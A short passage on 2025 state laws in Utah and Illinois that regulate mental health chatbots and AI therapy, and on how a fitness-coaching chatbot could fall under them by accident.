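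Some states regulate chatbots. A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, restricts the sale of users' health information and prohibits companies from using what people type to target advertisements. Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional the same year. An exercise coach that writes its own messages could come under these laws without its makers intending it, if users discuss their depression and it responds as a therapist would.
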